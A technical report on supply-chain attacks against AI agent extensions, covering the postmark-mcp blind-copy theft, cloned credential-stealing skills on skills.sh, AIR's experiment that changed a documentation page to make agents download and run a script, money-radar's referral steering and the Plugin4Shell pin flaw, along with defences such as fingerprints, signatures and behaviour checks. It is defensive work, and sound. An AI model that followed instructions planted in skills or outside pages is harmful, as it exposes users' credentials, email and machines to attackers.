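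In one of Zenity's examples, a malicious skill went unnoticed for several months while it collected over 250,000 installs and became one of the 150 most popular skills on a leading registry. Zenity's product page, *Your Skills Might Be Working For Someone Else*, equates these installs with a quarter of a million machines, but an install count does not measure the number of machines. Zenity does not say in its announcement whether the skill was harmful from the start, so the case may not involve a delayed attack. It is still good evidence that a malicious skill can go undetected despite being popular and publicly listed for months.

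More than 30% of the dangerous skills Zenity found made the agent download and run files from an attacker's server. A sandbox is well suited to detecting these skills if the server sends the harmful file during the test.

The number of skills Zenity tested is unclear. The product page gives the number as thousands, and the announcement reports dozens of malicious ones. Zenity's conference talk *Promptware EOD* refers to tens of thousands of skills and hundreds of malicious ones. The figures may come from different stages of the work. The announcement gives no false-alarm or miss rates, so a reviewer can't yet compare AI Total with SkillSentry or SkillDetonate.

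### One long run or many short ones

A reviewer with limited time can test an extension for longer before admitting it, or test it again after listing. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, the cloned skills that reached 1.7 million installs were harmless when they appeared in a registry on 5 July 2026, became malicious on 11 July, and were still trending when Zenity found them on 1 August while running another batch. A month-long test of the 5 July files would have revealed nothing, because the sandbox would have kept the old files. Testing a fresh copy every day would have given the reviewer a first chance to detect the change by 12 July.

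That test would also have needed a task that required installing or starting the software, because the agent opened the setup guide containing the harmful instruction only for such tasks.

| What starts the harm | A longer run before admission | Repeated short runs after listing |
|---|---|---|
| Time since installation | Works if the run outlasts the delay | Fails if every run starts afresh |
| Number of uses | Works if the tester makes enough calls | Fails if every run starts afresh |
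| A calendar date | Works if the tester moves the clock far enough | Can work once the date arrives |
| An update | Fails | Can work with a fresh copy |
| A changed outside page | Fails unless it changes during the run | Can work after the change |
| Another extension | Works only if the tester installs both | Works only if the tester installs both |

Repeated runs leave a period in which users already have the harmful version. Suppose the reviewer tests every *T* days and each test has an independent chance *d* of catching the attack. The next test comes *T*/2 days after the change on average, and each failure adds another *T* days, so the average time to detection is

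*T*(1/*d* − 1/2)

With weekly tests and SkillDetonate's 87% detection rate, the average delay before detection is about four and a half days. If each test has only a 30% chance of detecting the extension, the delay is almost 20 days. The formula underestimates the delay when the tests all lack the same trigger, so the tasks should vary between rounds.

At SkillDetonate's speed, testing all 64,000 skills on ClawHub would take about 113 machines if done daily and 16 if done weekly. A 2% false-alarm rate would produce nearly 1,300 alarms in the first round, though reviewers could recognise many of them when they recurred in later rounds. An organisation with 30 extensions could test them all on one machine in about 77 minutes, so it could easily do this every week. Because so many of the older attacks arrived through updates, most organisations would probably gain more from weekly tests than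 from extending the first run from an hour to a day.

Retesting is less dependable for remote MCP servers because they may disappear. Padilla confirmed 464 servers in one round of measurements, and 41.6% of them were gone about three days later. If an approved server is missing at the next test, the reviewer has no result to support renewing the approval and needs to test whatever later returns at the same address.

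Starting every run in a fresh environment erases the call counts, memory and saved files that some attacks depend on. The reviewer could use fresh environments for most tests but also keep one test agent running for months with the approved extensions installed, giving it ordinary work every week. This agent would have a better chance of revealing attacks that need several sessions.

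## Controlling updates and changed tool descriptions

Weekly retesting can find a harmful update only after some people have installed it. An organisation can do better by holding each change for review, but it first has to notice the change. A change after approval makes a previously harmless extension harmful after somebody has accepted it, and it can happen in several places.

| What changes | What can stay the same |
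|---|---|
| The extension's own package, through a new version | Its name, its publisher and its tool descriptions |
| The tool descriptions that a server sends | The server's address and version number |
| The program behind a remote server's address | The address and the tool descriptions |
| A package that the extension depends on | The extension's version number and its own files |

A check can detect changes only in the parts of an extension it examines. Deadbugz changed its tool descriptions after a client's third call but kept the same address, so a check of the address alone would miss the change. Outside pages that an extension reads can also change, and they need separate checks.

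### postmark-mcp

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email such as password resets and receipts. Its owner, ActiveCampaign, was developing an MCP server for it on GitHub when another developer copied the code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp. Koi found that this copy worked properly for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address at a domain linked to the developer.

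Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) dates Koi's report to 25 September 2025. A reviewer of the earlier versions would have found little to object to. The npm account was not new, and it linked to the GitHub profile of an active developer in Paris with a history of ordinary projects. Even the malicious version had no obfuscated code and downloaded no malware. Emails sent by an agent still arrived and the tool reported success, so the model had no sign of the extra recipient.

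Koi admits that its figures for the damage are mostly guesses. The only measured figure is the package's download count, about 1,500 a week. Koi assumed that a fifth of these downloads were in active use, that they represented 300 organisations, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. The number of victims may be much smaller, because build servers often reinstall packages from scratch, and one organisation can easily download a package dozens of times a week.

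The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. The deletion stopped new installations, but existing ones kept copying email. Koi advised users to uninstall the server, search their mail logs for the address, and replace any password or key that had passed through email.

Pinning the package to version 1.0.15 would have prevented the theft. Comparing the two versions would also have prevented it, because a new recipient in an email tool is easy to question when it is the only change. Comparing tool descriptions would have found nothing, since Koi reports that nothing else had changed. Semgrep points out that anyone who took the server from ActiveCampaign's own GitHub page would have avoided the attack. The publisher's record is usually weak evidence, but this package was an unofficial copy from its first version, and a reviewer could have found that out in a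 few minutes.

### The look-alike skills on skills.sh

In the summer of 2026, Zenity found cloned skills on skills.sh, a public registry run by the web company Vercel. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes how attackers copied real skills, gave the copies similar names and left them clean while the install counts grew. They then added instructions for the agent to collect login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and access tokens, and to send them to the attackers' servers along with details of the machine. In the case that Zenity dated, the attackers waited six days before adding these instructions.

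Zenity stresses that the 1.7 million installs of one family are an aggregate count, not a number of victims. Some installs may have happened while the skill was still harmless. The figure is better evidence that the copies had become well established in the registry, which made them look safe to later users.

Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and their repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's disclosure. As with postmark-mcp, anyone who had installed a skill had to delete it by hand, and copies may remain in other repositories.

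Pinning the version would have protected people who installed the skills during the six harmless days, but not those who arrived later, because the first version they saw was already malicious. The registry still showed these later users install counts and rankings based on the harmless version. A marketplace that shows such numbers should arguably reset them, or at least mark them, when a skill's contents change substantially.

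Zenity also found hundreds of empty packages with reserved names, apparently prepared for later attacks. An empty package will pass any scan, so a registry could refuse to list one or treat its first real contents as a new submission.

### How often honest extensions change

Blocking every change to an extension would also block legitimate updates. To measure how often extensions change, Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the entire official MCP registry in August 2026. It listed 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Kraishan compared the servers' descriptions, packages and remote addresses across the 37,160 transitions from one version to the next.

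Of the 8,900 servers, 51.1% had changed something they advertised, and 40.6% had made what Kraishan calls a silent change, where the identifiers stay the same but the meaning or destination changes. Silent changes can be harmless, since they include rewritten descriptions, which are common.

A more worrying group of 370 servers (4.2%) kept their registry names but moved their remote addresses to different hosts. Kraishan considers this the closest thing to a rug pull that registry data can show, and the protocol does not report the change to people who have already installed the server. Most of these moves were probably changes of hosting company, but a reviewer should still look at them again because whoever runs the new host receives every later tool call.

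Servers with silent changes also had about three times the odds of a serious security finding. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the findings came from a pattern scan that was right only 56% of the time when Kraishan checked a sample by hand, and most were weaknesses such as missing authentication. Project size may also explain the association, since larger projects may change more often and give the scan more code to flag.

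*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry for 89 days, from the end of April to late July. About three-quarters of the servers never changed. Over 30 days, 11.9% of records changed in some way and 3.3% changed their description. Kraishan's percentages are much higher, but they leave out servers with only one version. As a share of all 21,643 servers, Kraishan's 51.1% becomes 21%, close to the quarter that Bharti saw change.

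Bharti also warns against a tempting calculation. About 1.5% of records change on a typical day, so one might expect the share that has changed after 30 days to be

1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 ≈ 35.8%

The measured share is only a third of that because the same servers change repeatedly, while the formula treats each day's changes as spread evenly over all servers. The busiest 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes, each changing about once every nine days. An organisation's workload will therefore depend mostly on whether it uses a few of these servers.

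Neither study could observe full tool descriptions, the text that matters most. The registry does not store them, and the description that Bharti tracked is a summary of at most 100 characters. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, came closer by calling the tools. They sent the same requests to 59 tools on 16 published servers eleven times over eleven weeks, with every version number pinned, and seven tools changed their answers. Three were weather tools that returned new content. One recommended Amazon documentation, and its recommendations gradually changed completely. The other three changed the form of their error messages after a reinstallation brought in a newer version of a library. None of these changes looked malicious, but pinning the version numbers did not prevent them.

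### What an alarm on every change costs

A single organisation with thirty extensions would get around 13 alarms a month if every change to a registry record raised one and the extensions changed at the typical rate of about 1.5% a day. A reviewer could check all of them properly.

The review work grows quickly if the agent software sends the alarms to users instead. In a company where 200 people use the same 30 extensions, the same changes would produce about 2,600 prompts a month. Nearly all would concern harmless updates, and people would soon learn to click "approve" without reading. It is much better for one person to review each change once for everyone.

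Reviewing changes is harder for a registry. Bharti counted 38.7 changed descriptions a day in the last month of the study, which would take about six and a half hours to review at ten minutes each. Changes of any kind came to roughly 180 a day, which would take 30 hours at the same rate.

Bharti found that rechecking only the 5% of servers that change most often would catch about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Past changes do predict future ones, but only 5% of servers had any earlier description change to rank them by, and about half of the description changes came from servers too new to have a history. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever its fingerprint changes and rechecking the whole catalogue from time to time.

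### Fingerprints and renewed consent

A computer calculates a fingerprint from a file's contents, so changing even one character changes the fingerprint. The reviewer saves the fingerprint of whatever they approved, and the agent software recalculates it before loading the extension. If the two differ, the software should keep using the approved copy, or stop using the extension, until somebody approves the new contents.

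For a remote server, the reviewer can fingerprint only the tool descriptions the server sends. The client must compare fingerprints every time it fetches the list, because checking only at start-up would miss a change during a session. The reviewer and the client must also process the text identically when they compute the fingerprints. Bharti once compared fingerprints from two programs that handled spaces differently and got 34 false reports of a change among 781 entries.

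A fingerprint shows that something changed but not what, so the reviewer also needs to keep the old text. Comparing the two versions is far quicker than the original review. For postmark-mcp, the reviewer would have had only one changed line to check.

Docker has built its MCP catalogue around this kind of review. The catalogue pins each server to a commit, an exact snapshot of its source code. Any move to a newer commit goes through a separate request. Claude Code and Codex read the changes and label the risks, and then a person decides whether to approve the request. This keeps the human workload manageable, but the new code may contain text meant to mislead the models. Docker therefore treats agents that read untrusted code as untrusted themselves.

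Other extension systems may not control updates at all. According to Red Hat (2026), a user who reinstalls a Claude Code plugin can get whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment, with no pinned version or fingerprint. One malicious commit to that branch would reach everyone who installed the plugin afterwards.

### Signed definitions

A fingerprint has to come from a source the attacker cannot alter, and a user installing an extension for the first time has no earlier copy to compare it with. Digital signatures address part of this problem. The publisher signs a tool definition with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether it has changed since.

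ETDI, which Bhatt, Narajala and Habler proposed in 2025, applies this idea to MCP. It ties tool definitions to a verified provider through OAuth, a common system for granting access between online services. Approved definitions are immutable, so a provider who wants to change one has to issue a new definition, which the client can recognise as new and submit for approval. Access rules then limit what the tool may do.

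Signing tool definitions would help against a stranger who copies a well-known tool's description, since the stranger could not produce the original provider's signature. It would also make changes like the one in Deadbugz visible. But a signature shows only who made a definition, and a dishonest publisher can sign a harmful one. For example, the developer of postmark-mcp could have signed both version 1.0.15 and the harmful version 1.0.16.

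Chen and colleagues raise the more basic objection that these schemes bind only the definition, and a program can change its behaviour without changing its definition. For example, postmark-mcp could add the extra recipient without changing any tool description. Signed definitions are therefore most useful against prompt injection in the description, and they need a separate fingerprint of the code where the code is available.

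### What the July 2026 specification leaves to clients

The 28 July 2026 version of MCP makes changed tool lists easier to notice, but it leaves the response to the client (the agent software that connects to the server). Tool lists now arrive in a fixed order and specify how long a client may keep using a stored copy, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). These changes are meant to improve efficiency, but the fixed order also helps with fingerprinting, because a list whose order varied could set off an alarm when no tool had changed.

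According to the changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026), tool lists no longer vary between connections. If a server follows this rule, a reviewer who fetches the list should see the same one as every user. A malicious server may not follow it, so users' own software still has to compare the list it receives with the reviewed one.

Servers can also announce changes to their tool lists. Under the tools section of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification, a server that has declared this feature "SHOULD" notify subscribed clients. In technical standards, "should" means a strong recommendation, not a requirement. Even a required notice would tell the client only that the list had changed, and it would come from the server that the client is trying to check.

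The announcement does not describe fingerprints, signatures or any requirement to ask the user again when a tool changes. Chen and colleagues note that MCP's security group lists tool identity and changes at runtime among its open problems. The protocol lets servers label a tool as read-only or destructive, and an agent could use these labels to decide when to ask for permission. But according to a post by Model Context Protocol (2026), clients must not trust the labels unless they trust the server.

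Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the new version moves security enforcement from the protocol to developers and users' machines. For changed tools, enforcement was already largely left to them. An organisation should ask the maker of its agent software whether the product compares tool lists with the approved ones and what it does when they differ, because it cannot infer either from the product's support for the new specification.

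### Plugin4Shell

Many plugin marketplaces pin each plugin to a reviewed commit, but in September 2026 it became known that four of the most widely used coding agents did not fully check the pin. AIR found the flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, and describes it in *Plugin4Shell*. Each agent requested the pinned commit without confirming that it had received that commit. Somebody who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report a correct installation.

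The attack would have worked on plugins installed long before. Trent (2026) points out in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so the swap needed no action from the user. An attacker did need control of the repository, which the original author has and others can acquire. AIR's earlier *SkillJacking* research covered 925 skills whose repositories could be taken over, with 134,000 affected agents by the firm's own count.

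The remedy is simple. After fetching the code, the agent works out which commit it actually has and stops if this is not the pinned one. AIR had built working demonstrations in May and told the makers in June. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, gives the state of the fixes four days after AIR published its findings:

| Product | Status on 21 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
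| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix released |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring the product |

A marketplace cannot fix this for its users because the mistake happens inside the agent. According to AIR, a marketplace could block one form of the attack by accepting plugins only from hosts such as GitHub that refuse the misleading names it uses. But this would exclude other hosts the agents officially support and would not help Gemini CLI users.

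AIR sells a competing marketplace and says its customers were not affected. Its figure of millions of affected agents is based on the number of people using the four products, not on known attacks. The flaw itself is well established, though, since two of the makers released fixes for it. Reviewers should compare the installed files with the approved ones rather than accept the agent's own report that it installed the right version.

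### Dependencies under a pinned version

A correctly enforced pin can still leave much of a server's code free to change. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports tests by James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company. One MCP server in Corelight's lab, pinned to a single release, ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although nobody had changed its settings. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the one that handles encryption.

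This happened because the assistants started the server with a launcher that downloads a Python package and runs it in one step. The project had a lock file, which lists the exact version and fingerprint of every dependency, but the launcher did not use it and selected the dependencies again each time it rebuilt the server's environment. The visible version number stayed the same throughout. ProbeID's three changed error messages had a similar cause.

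Nothing in Corelight's account suggests that any of the new packages was malicious, but a malicious one could have reached the 11 management systems, including the company's firewall, to which the workstation's MCP servers made over 1,600 connections a week. A hijacked package may be available for only minutes or hours, but a machine that fetches new dependencies every couple of days has many chances to pick one up.

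Corelight then looked at 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or whenever someone installed the server or built an image of it. This shows that the problem affects more than one project, though the sample was not random. After Lagermann contacted the maintainers and hosts, one company added the issue to its security reviews and another began repackaging its server.

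Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* explains why a looser rule, such as letting the package tool accept only small patch releases of a dependency, is not enough. The attackers behind the 2025 npm compromises published their malicious versions as patch releases, so this rule would have let them in.

Complete freezing worked in Corelight's test. The team pinned five servers to exact commits, installed each once from a lock file with fingerprints, started them without the launcher, and turned off their update checks. Over two weeks and 457 starts, the installed packages always matched the original list.

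### Checking behaviour again

An organisation cannot freeze a program that runs on somebody else's machine. ProbeID handles this case by checking whether a tool still gives the answers it gave when the organisation admitted it.

At admission, the system generates up to 512 valid requests for each tool and stores the answers. It removes details that naturally vary, such as timestamps. Later it resends a secret random selection of these requests and scores how much each new answer differs from the stored one, from 0 to 1. If the average difference is too large, it refuses to use the tool. The selection must stay secret because a malicious server that recognised the test requests could answer them correctly and change its answers to all others.

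The number of requests matters most when a change affects few of them. If a change affects one request in twenty, the formula for repeated clean runs gives a 19% chance that 32 random requests all miss it, and a 4% chance that 64 do. These figures assume that the system flags a tool after a single wrong answer. ProbeID's standard measure is less strict, and in one test it missed changes of this size on 14 of 22 tools even after using every stored request.

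Chen and colleagues replaced some of an agent's tools with altered versions that kept the original descriptions, then tested the system with that agent on 16 tasks.

| | Without ProbeID | With ProbeID |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that returned a wrong value | 93 of 1,476 (6.3%) | 20 of 1,159 (1.7%) |
| Tasks with at least one wrong value | 15 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Calls refused | None | 102 |

Wrong calls fell sharply, but more than half of the tasks still contained a wrong value. All the remaining errors came from two tools. One worked on data that an earlier call had to create, and the test requests never created any. The other accepted only seven different requests, none of which revealed the change. More testing of the same kind would not have helped with either.

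The agent completed every task by the benchmark's standard, with or without the wrong values. A user who checked only whether the agent finished would have missed them, which is a good reason to compare answers directly.

ProbeID also cannot detect a side effect that leaves the answer unchanged. A server that copies every email to a stranger and then reports "sent" would pass. Sending 512 emails to check an email tool is also impractical, so the method suits tools that only read data or that have a safe test account.

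The number of requests a check needs depends heavily on how the system compares answers. The agent test used every stored request, up to 512 for each tool, and Chen and colleagues say a full check can take minutes on a slow remote tool. At 512 requests per tool, thirty servers with four tools each would need about 61,000 calls per round. An exact comparison, which counts any difference as a full mismatch, caught every detectable replacement in the agent study with 64 requests per tool, or about 7,700 calls per round for the same thirty servers. It suits tools that always give the same answer to the same request, but it would raise an alarm every day for a weather service because the answers change.

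A legitimate update can also fail the check, and someone must then review the tool and record new answers. If the tool was already malicious at admission, ProbeID will preserve the malicious behaviour.

The available checks therefore cover different changes:

| Change | Fingerprint of the files | Fingerprint of tool descriptions | Comparison of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New package version | Detects it | Only if the descriptions change | Only if the answers change |
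| New descriptions from a remote server | No files to check | Detects it | Only if the answers change |
| New program behind a remote address | No files to check | Only if the descriptions change | Only if the answers change |
| New dependency | Only if it covers the dependencies | Only if the descriptions change | Only if the answers change |

A remote server that leaves its tool descriptions and answers unchanged but starts copying the data it receives would pass all three checks. An organisation that can't accept this risk should run its own copy of the server from frozen code, if the publisher makes the code available, or avoid giving the server sensitive data.

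### How long to wait before updating

Many organisations wait a fixed period before installing updates, hoping that someone else will discover a bad one first. This works well against hijacked packages. tl;dr sec summarises an attack on Axios, a JavaScript package with around 100 million weekly downloads, in which the attackers published a malicious dependency only minutes before the Axios releases that used it. A rule against installing packages less than a day old would have blocked both the dependency and those releases when they appeared.

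Such attacks tend to be discovered quickly, since the real maintainers may notice a release they did not make and several companies scan popular registries continuously. When the publisher turns malicious, there is no honest owner to raise the alarm. A one-week wait would have failed in three such cases: Zenity found the skills on skills.sh 21 days after the harmful change, a developer recognised the event-stream attack after 46 days, and nobody reported ShadyPanda for about 18 months.

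If everybody waited before installing new releases, waiting would work less well against attacks that people discover through odd behaviour in use, as with event-stream. This is less of a problem for attacks that scanners can find, because a scanner reads a new release immediately and does not need anyone to install it.

The waiting period for updates has to cover dependencies as well as the extension, because a wait on the extension alone would not have stopped the launcher in Corelight's lab. It cannot cover a program on a remote server, since the operator's changes reach everyone immediately. A client can at least hold back new tool descriptions from such a server.

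The main argument against waiting is that updates also repair security flaws. *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out* (rulestack, 2026) describes one in the reference MCP server for Git. A setting was supposed to confine the server to one repository, but a nested .git file inside that repository could let it reach outside. Version 2026.10.28 fixed this. Anyone who had frozen an earlier version kept the flaw, and every check for unexpected changes would have passed.

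With Plugin4Shell, an organisation that delayed its agent updates for safety would also have delayed the fix that made its plugin pins work. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of them were important for security.

Delaying updates can cause nearly as many compromises as it prevents. Suppose, using invented figures, that one update in 1,000 is malicious and that 80% of these are discovered within a week. Waiting a week then prevents 0.8 compromises per 1,000 updates. If one update in 20 fixes a serious flaw, and each extra week without the fix carries a 1% chance of compromise, the delay also causes 0.5 compromises per 1,000 updates. Fairly small changes to these figures would reverse the result. Nobody seems to have measured the real values for agent extensions.

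It is probably better to treat security fixes differently from other updates. In the same example, installing the 50 security fixes at once and delaying the other 950 updates would keep nearly all the benefit of waiting without delaying the fixes. But an attacker can describe a malicious update as an urgent security fix, so somebody has to read the changes before approving immediate installation. Genuine fixes are often short, which makes this easier. If the update also adds a new network address or requires more access, the reviewer has good reason to slow down.

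Freezing also means that someone has to regularly check the frozen versions against newly published flaws. Lagermann has the servers he maintains checked every night and updates any affected ones the next morning, recording what changed. For other people's servers, he recommends following the maintainers' advice on when to update. That is sensible when an honest project has a security flaw, but it would have led postmark-mcp users to install the malicious version 1.0.16.

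## Checking the outside pages an extension relies on

Pinning keeps an extension's own files and dependencies from changing, but many skills also have the agent consult a source outside the package, such as a documentation page, a product list or the latest release of a tool. The source's owner can change it without publishing an update to the extension. The damage depends on how the agent uses the source. A changed product list can bias an answer, and the agent may run a program because a setup guide was changed.

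### The AIR experiment

AIR Security, the firm behind the harmless test skill of June 2026, published its account on 22 June. The skill, brand-landingpage, asked users about their brand and then designed a web page for them with Stitch, a real Google tool. According to Hoppe, AIR said the preparation took less than an hour. Hoppe still considers the skill competently written.

The skill needed Stitch's software kit, and it sent the agent to a documentation page for the installation steps. The page's address contained the name Stitch but belonged to AIR. The Hacker News (2026) gives the fullest account of what AIR did with it:

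1. AIR pointed the address at Google's genuine documentation, so anyone who followed the link saw a plausible setup page.
2. It offered the skill to a GitHub repository that held 156 skills and had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like. The repository accepted the skill after a few days, and the skill then appeared with the repository's star count.
3. It tested the skill against scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those built into skills.sh. All of them rated it safe.
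4. It ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.
5. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page. The new version told the agent to download and run a script.

The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. AIR reports that it reached about 26,000 agents this way, some of them on corporate accounts.

Hoppe points out that the skill's instructions would have been good practice in an honest skill. A new tool changes quickly, so a careful author might well send the agent to the current documentation and let it install the tool. Only the address was wrong, and a reviewer who did not know where Google keeps its Stitch documentation had no obvious reason to question it.

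At least two automated audits noted the address. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *brand-landingpage* (2026), a 23 April audit of a skill with the same name and link, listed the outside download but described the address as the vendor's own domain. Skillstore's *brand-landingpage* reported the links and classed them as legitimate documentation. Both audits identified the right thing to investigate but guessed the owner, apparently from the name.

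ClawHub's scanner was more cautious about a similar skill that also used Stitch and has no known connection to AIR. It rated the skill suspicious, with medium confidence, because the skill might install packages and ask for a secret key that its listing did not mention (ClawHub, *Brand Frontend*, 2026). A marketplace can check for such omissions without knowing anything about the outside page, although the check would also flag skills from honest authors who fill in their listings carelessly.

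### What other records confirm

Hoppe traced the experiment on GitHub in September 2026. Those records support AIR's description of the method better than its claims about scale.

| AIR's claim | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|
| A popular repository accepted the skill | The pull request and its review on GitHub |
| The skill contained no malicious code | The file itself, still online on 23 September |
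| Scanners rated it safe | The audits by Gen Agent Trust Hub and Skillstore |
| AIR later changed the page | None on GitHub, which keeps no history of outside pages |
| The changed page reached 26,000 agents | None, since only AIR received the email addresses |

Install counts provide a rough check on the last claim. Claude Marketplaces' *brand-landingpage* lists 20,200 installs, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026) lists 27,500, and Vibe Index's *brand-landingpage* (2026) lists 30,624. AIR's figure of 26,000 falls within this range, though the counts may come from different dates.

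AIR's figure is a little odd, because AIR says it counted agents that ran the script. Those should be a good deal fewer than the installs, since some people never use a skill they install and others would have used it only before the page changed. The figure is still possible, because some users may have installed the skill in ways the install counters miss. But it would be easier to believe if AIR had reported installs and completed scripts separately.

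AIR now describes the result as having "seized control" of the agents, but the script only collected an email address. How much further a real attacker could have gone would have depended on each agent's permissions. AIR was also about to launch a marketplace of vetted skills when it published the experiment. These points don't affect the main finding, because a single agent would have been enough to demonstrate it.

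The skill was still available on GitHub three months after AIR publicly explained what it was. Whoever controls the page's address can change the page again, and a stranger could take over the address if AIR lets the registration lapse.

### money-radar

A publisher can also use an outside source to cause harm without any malware. Unit 42 found a financial adviser skill on ClawHub called money-radar, which compared banks, brokers, crypto exchanges and money-transfer services for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. The skill fetched a list covering eight product categories and required the agent to use the referral link in each entry.

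The publisher could switch the list to products that paid a higher commission, and the agent would present them as its own advice. Unit 42 contrasts this with ordinary affiliate fraud, in which somebody hijacks a link that a person was already going to click. Here the skill also produced the recommendation. Unit 42 shows that the publisher could make such a switch, but does not report a case in which the list changed for the worse.

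Referral links are common on comparison websites, and some of the recommended products may have been good. But the agent's advice depends on what pays the publisher, and to the user it looks the same as advice that doesn't. A scanner looking for stolen files or downloaded programs would detect only a request for a product list.

Unit 42 recommends comparing an extension's network connections with its documentation and treating any discrepancy as a warning. This skill had no discrepancy because its instructions openly included the request. However, Unit 42 had already seen the site's domain in paste-jacking campaigns, which replace the text a person copies from a web page, so a reviewer who looked up the domain might have had good reason to refuse the skill.

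Malware campaigns used changeable pages before AIR did. Early attackers on ClawHub sent Mac users through text-sharing sites, which let the attackers replace the malware without editing the published skill.

### Exposure and malice

AIR also surveyed 142,836 skills and found that 12.4%, or about 17,700, relied on at least one outside source that it rated untrusted. SiliconANGLE's *AIR Security launches with $50M to build a firewall for AI agents* (2026) reports a similar total of more than 17,800 add-ons, with 6.7 million combined installations, and describes the sources as unverified.

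Other companies have measured related things and got very different shares:

| Who measured | What they counted | Share of skills |
|---|---|---|
| Snyk | Skills that fetch outside content and act on it | 2.9% |
| AIR | Skills relying on a source that AIR rates untrusted | 12.4% |
| PromptArmor | Skills that include any outside package or address | 52.1% |

PromptArmor examined 1,046,413 skills and used by far the broadest definition of an outside dependency. A rule against all outside packages and addresses would reject more than half of those skills, though most of the rejected skills are presumably harmless.

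AIR's figure measures exposure, meaning that an unverified person could change what the agent reads, not that anyone intends to. A volunteer who keeps a skill's documentation on a personal website might get an untrusted rating and never harm anyone. A reviewer would need evidence about the page's contents or its owner's conduct to call the skill malicious.

The confirmed rate of malice is far lower, at 0.16% of skills in the sandbox study by Liu and colleagues. If that rate applied to AIR's collection, and every malicious skill there relied on an untrusted source, about one exposed skill in 80 would be malicious. The true share could be higher because the sandbox study missed some attacks, or lower because many malicious skills don't rely on outside sources. Either way, the rating is more useful for deciding which skills to review first than which to reject. AIR sells a filter for such skills,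 so it has a commercial interest in defining "untrusted" strictly.

A source that deserves a good rating today can later change hands. AIR's *SkillJacking* research concerns sources that honest authors had chosen and later abandoned, but the published summaries differ on the details. AIR says it took over the repositories behind 925 skills. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air*, written by one of AIR's investors, says the skills were pulling dependencies and prompts from dead links, which AIR then registered.

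A correctly enforced pin keeps the old files in use if a stranger takes over the repository that holds the skill, but it has no effect if the stranger takes over a link inside the skill. Both summaries put the number of affected agents at about 134,000, or roughly 145 per skill. Sequoia Capital says AIR took control of those agents, but an agent would still have had to use the skill, fetch the new content and follow it.

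Programmers often invent a domain name for an example without checking whether somebody could buy it. *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the security company Manifold Security found such domains in 359,000 GitHub files and 349 skills, and that they were redirecting visitors to scams. The skills' developers may have been careless rather than malicious. The domain example.com is reserved for examples, so nobody can buy it.

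A page can direct an agent to something unsafe even if the page's owner is reliable. Some websites publish an llms.txt file to guide language models through their documentation. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers found references to unclaimed names in these files on 120 domains. An attacker could register one of these names and wait for an agent to install whatever the attacker put there. A reviewer who checked only the website's owner would miss this risk.

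### Listing the sources and checking their owners

A reviewer first needs to know which outside sources an extension uses. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) explains that skills have no standard way to declare what they depend on, so the reviewer has to search the header, the instructions and the scripts. *Authoring Agent Skills* (2026) advises checking every outside address against the skill's stated purpose. It also helps to note what the agent does with each address, since a link that credits an author is much less concerning than a page of installation steps.

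If PromptArmor's rate holds, about 16 of an organisation's 30 extensions would refer to an outside package or address. At ten minutes each, one person could check them in under three hours. The same work would take one person nearly three years for the 64,000 skills on ClawHub, so a marketplace would have to automate most of it or require authors to declare their sources.

Any such list will have gaps, because a script can assemble an address while it runs and listed pages can link to others. A sandbox run will reveal some of these addresses if the test reaches them.

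The safest way to check a page's owner is to find the documentation through the company's own website. For the brand-landingpage skill, this would have led to Google's real Stitch site within a minute or two, and its address would not have matched the one in the skill. The two audits appear to have relied on the address's name instead. On a shared host such as GitHub or a text-sharing site, the reviewer has to identify the account that controls the page, because every account benefits from the host's good reputation.

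Requiring official sources removes some functionality because it excludes useful guides by independent authors. The result of a check can also become outdated. Registration and renewal dates are public for many domains, so a reviewer can at least see which domains are new and which are about to lapse.

Li and colleagues want marketplaces to state exactly what a review has established, because a scan alone doesn't justify calling a skill "vetted". An accurate label for brand-landingpage would have been something like "files scanned, outside pages not checked". The marketplace could have added this with almost no effort, though many users would probably have ignored it.

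### Storing a reviewed copy

An organisation can save a copy of the outside page when it reviews the skill, and change the skill so that the agent reads that copy. The copy is then part of the package, so the package's fingerprint covers it. In AIR's experiment, a copy made during the first weeks would have contained Google's genuine documentation, and the later change to the page would not have reached the agent.

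The main drawback is that the copy goes out of date. Old installation steps may stop working, and an agent that gets stuck may search the web for new ones, which brings back the original problem. An old guide may also recommend a version with a known security flaw. If the guide tells the agent to install the latest version of a package, the organisation needs to pin that package as well.

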